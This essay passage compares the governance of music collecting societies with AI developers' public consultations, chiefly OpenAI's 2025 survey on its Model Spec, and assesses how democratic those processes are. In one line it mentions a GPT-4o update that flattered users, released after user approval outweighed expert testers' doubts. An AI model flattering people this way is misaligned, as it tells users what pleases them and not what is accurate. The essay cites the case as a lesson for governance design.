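An intermediary in a public consultation can similarly take a share of influence. Suppose a developer asks a disability charity what blind users want from picture descriptions, and the charity reports three requests from its members and two priorities of its own. The charity's priorities may be sensible, and its staff may know more than most members. But if the developer can't tell which items came from members, it will credit blind users with wishes that none of them expressed. The charity could avoid this by labelling its own proposals, much as Belgium separated the publishers' payment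 from the authors'.

Input can also pass through several intermediaries. A survey company chooses participants, a platform groups their answers, a researcher summarises the groups, and a manager reads the summary. Each can change the emphasis a little without anyone having approved the total effect.

### Supervision from outside

The antitrust decrees on ASCAP and BMI, with their open-door rules and court-supervised fees, mainly protect customers and competition. ASCAP also has to publish a list of the works it represents. The US Justice Department has reviewed the decrees twice since 2014 and left them in place.

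The decrees contain much less about how a society divides its money. ASCAP's decree requires it to give primary consideration to performances, as measured by objective surveys, but allows bonuses, thresholds and proxies. No American regulator approves the value a society assigns to a theme song or the number of plays at which it counts a song as a hit.

ASCAP defended this arrangement to the Copyright Office. It argued that its rules are a contract between the society and its members, who elect the board that writes the rules, so neither customers nor the government should decide how members share their own money. ASCAP publishes the rules and lets members inspect the records behind their own payments. It also argued that songwriters can compare societies, that accurate payment helps attract and keep them, and that more regulation would raise ASCAP's costs and leave less to distribute.

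The argument works well against the venues, who mainly want to pay less. It is weaker for a little-known songwriter. SESAC and GMR may never invite her, and she can't easily compare what two societies would pay her if neither has a record of her performances in bars. BMI, SESAC and GMR also have private investors and no board elected by their members, so the argument's point about self-government applies only to ASCAP.

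The EU regulates the inside of a society more closely. Its 2014 directive on collective management includes the following rules:

- Different categories of members must have fair and balanced representation in decision-making.
- All members may attend and vote at the general assembly. Countries can allow restrictions based on how long someone has been a member or how much money they receive, provided that these are fair and proportionate.
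- The assembly decides the general policy on distribution and on the use of money that the society can't distribute.
- Each society publishes an annual transparency report, with audited financial information, within eight months of the end of its financial year.
- Societies must have a procedure for complaints, answer them in writing and give reasons when they reject one.

GEMA's classes show how much flexibility this leaves. The directive permits restrictions based on money received in principle, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a €30,000 threshold is proportionate. The reporting and complaints rules are firmer. They also help some non-members, because rightholders with a direct legal relationship with a society can use its complaints procedure. People who never took part in a developer's survey have no comparable right to complain to the developer.

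### OpenAI's survey from prompts to policy

Participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey didn't read the Model Spec. They saw invented requests on subjects where the right behaviour might be a matter of opinion. For each request, OpenAI generated three answers reflecting different views of how to respond, plus one from its GPT-4o model.

The 80% agreement between participants and the Model Spec is encouraging, particularly because agreement was high on principles such as honesty, fairness and objectivity. But the figure measures agreement with how one model, GPT-5 Thinking, interpreted an ambiguous document. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had already learned about people's preferences rather than what the written rules require.

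The researchers then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals:

1. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and suggested changes to the text. It kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'.
2. In the manual method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it.

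The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated method could handle far more people. Both inferred a general rule from opinions about particular answers, which is a large step, and OpenAI says the only way to check whether it was right is to ask people about the proposed rule.

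Some proposals clarified existing principles and others changed them. The research team kept rewriting proposals while OpenAI reviewed them internally and decided which to adopt. The company was less willing to change rules near the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy, which include the ones users can't override. Public input therefore had the least effect on the rules that people can't change for themselves.

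OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. A follow-up study by Hitzig and colleagues, published in January 2026, suggests that it could have, since 685 of the original participants came back to rank new answers. Voting on a dozen proposed changes would have taken each of them a few minutes. With 685 votes, the margin of error would have been about four percentage points, before allowing for any difference between those who returned and those who didn't.

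The follow-up tested whether criteria that participants had written could predict their preferences. When the criteria scored one answer above another, an individual participant agreed a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs, so they predict a group's overall preferences better than an individual's. OpenAI released the criteria as research data representing the participants' views, not its own, so the study gave participants no further say over the Model Spec.

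Google DeepMind's 2026 work on delegates and Meta's dataset of preferences from five countries are also research. They show how a company might gather views, but not who would act on them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment more ambitiously, as a way "to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used".

### How democratic was it?

In *Toward Democracy Levels for AI*, Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) propose a framework for judging how democratically an organisation makes decisions in a particular area. They intend it as milestones for AI projects, a guide for organisations that need more legitimacy and a standard for outside evaluators. They developed it partly in response to pilots such as Anthropic's 2023 constitution experiment.

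Because the framework is about decisions, a large and varied group of participants isn't enough for a high rating. In OpenAI's exercise, the public controlled only the preferences, which weren't binding. The company controlled every other step, from the questions to the final wording.

That puts the exercise near the bottom of such a scale, above asking nobody and well below having to follow the result. Anthropic's experiment gave participants more control over the text, since a fixed scoring rule determined which of the screened statements were used. But the result governed a research model. Anthropic itself later chose to include one principle from that work, on respect for disability rights, in the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

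A developer could move up the scale without giving the public complete control. For example, it might promise in advance to either adopt any proposal that 70% of a representative panel supports or publish a specific reason for refusing. The panel could then reconsider a refused proposal in light of that reason, though the developer would keep its veto.

Collecting societies would get mixed ratings too. ASCAP's members choose the people who make the rules, and GEMA's full members vote on the rules themselves. The MLC's songwriters have four votes that publishers can ignore, and most GEMA members have only a small say through delegates. Still, all these writers have some formal power over a decision, which OpenAI's participants did not have.

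### Who should have the last word

OpenAI's best argument for keeping the final decision is that participants saw one conversation at a time. Someone might reasonably prefer a chatbot that writes a persuasive message for a particular voter, but a single answer doesn't show that the same permission could let a campaign produce millions of them. Likewise, participants who wanted fewer restrictions on erotica didn't have to consider how to protect children. Staff also have to judge whether a model can tell a harmless request from a dangerous one.

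The flattering GPT-4o update supports this argument. OpenAI released it after trusting users' approval over expert testers' doubts, and a binding vote by those users would have led to the same mistake.

The opposing argument dates back to at least 1969, when Sherry Arnstein, a former US government adviser on citizen participation, ranked forms of participation on an eight-rung ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation on the fourth rung and called it tokenism when it was the only form of participation offered, because people had no assurance that anyone would act on what they said. By that standard, OpenAI's survey was consultation, however carefully the company considered the answers.

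People can feel better about a process without gaining any power over it. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested this with 181 people recruited online. Participants voted on proposals such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some then explored a map of other people's predicted views and listened to recordings of those people describing their experiences. Every participant saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the map nevertheless considered the process more legitimate and trusted it more.

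Losing voters have to accept some decisions in any democracy, so this result is useful. A developer could use such a map to explain honestly why it turned a proposal down, or to make a powerless consultation feel fair. A satisfaction survey wouldn't distinguish between these two uses. A better measure would be how many decisions changed because of what participants said.

The developer's argument is strongest for specific risks that participants couldn't have known about. Even then, the developer could often explain the risk and ask them again. Citizens' assemblies hear from experts before they decide, and a panel that understood the danger of mass persuasion might choose a narrower rule than either the original participants or the developer suggested. Asking again would take longer, and the developer might have to withhold details that would help an attacker.

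The argument is weaker when a proposal is rejected for ordinary business reasons. OpenAI's reviews also considered product changes already under way and practical limits on deployment. These are legitimate concerns, but they aren't hidden dangers, and an outsider can't tell for which kind of reason a particular proposal was rejected. Similarly, the MLC's publishers know more about matching songs than almost anyone, but some of them will also profit when matching fails.

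### What AI developers have already copied

Some of the societies' safeguards have a counterpart in public consultations about AI, though often a partial one.

| Safeguard in collecting societies | Counterpart in AI today |
|---|---|
| Published rules: ASCAP's distribution rules | Good: OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution |
| Published weights: the value of each kind of use | Partial: OpenAI released its survey data and one scoring formula, but no formula for its final decisions |
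| Access to your own record: ASCAP members can check the basis of their payments | Partial: the data are public, but participants receive no account of what happened to their views |
| Elected seats: ASCAP's board | None in OpenAI's survey or Anthropic's 2023 experiment |
| Regular reporting: the EU's annual transparency reports | Partial: developers publish studies when they choose to |
| Reasoned answers to complaints: the EU directive | Weak: OpenAI has feedback forms, but no comparable duty to reply with reasons |
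| Outside review: the Register's review of the MLC | None specifically for public input |
| Leaving: a songwriter can change societies | Partial: users can switch chatbots, but people affected by somebody else's chatbot can't |
| Independent control of funding: the MLC | None in OpenAI's survey |

Developers have thus done the most to publish their rules and data, which leaves them with most of their control, and the least to share decisions or submit them to an outsider.

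The streaming services that need the MLC's licence fund the organisation but do not control it. They have put a quarter of a billion dollars into setting it up and running it, according to DIMA's *U.S. Copyright Office’s Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026). They have only one nonvoting seat on its board, and if they disagree with the MLC about its reasonable costs, a panel of copyright judges can settle the amount. By contrast, a developer that runs its own survey pays the researchers, approves the questions and can decide not to run another survey.
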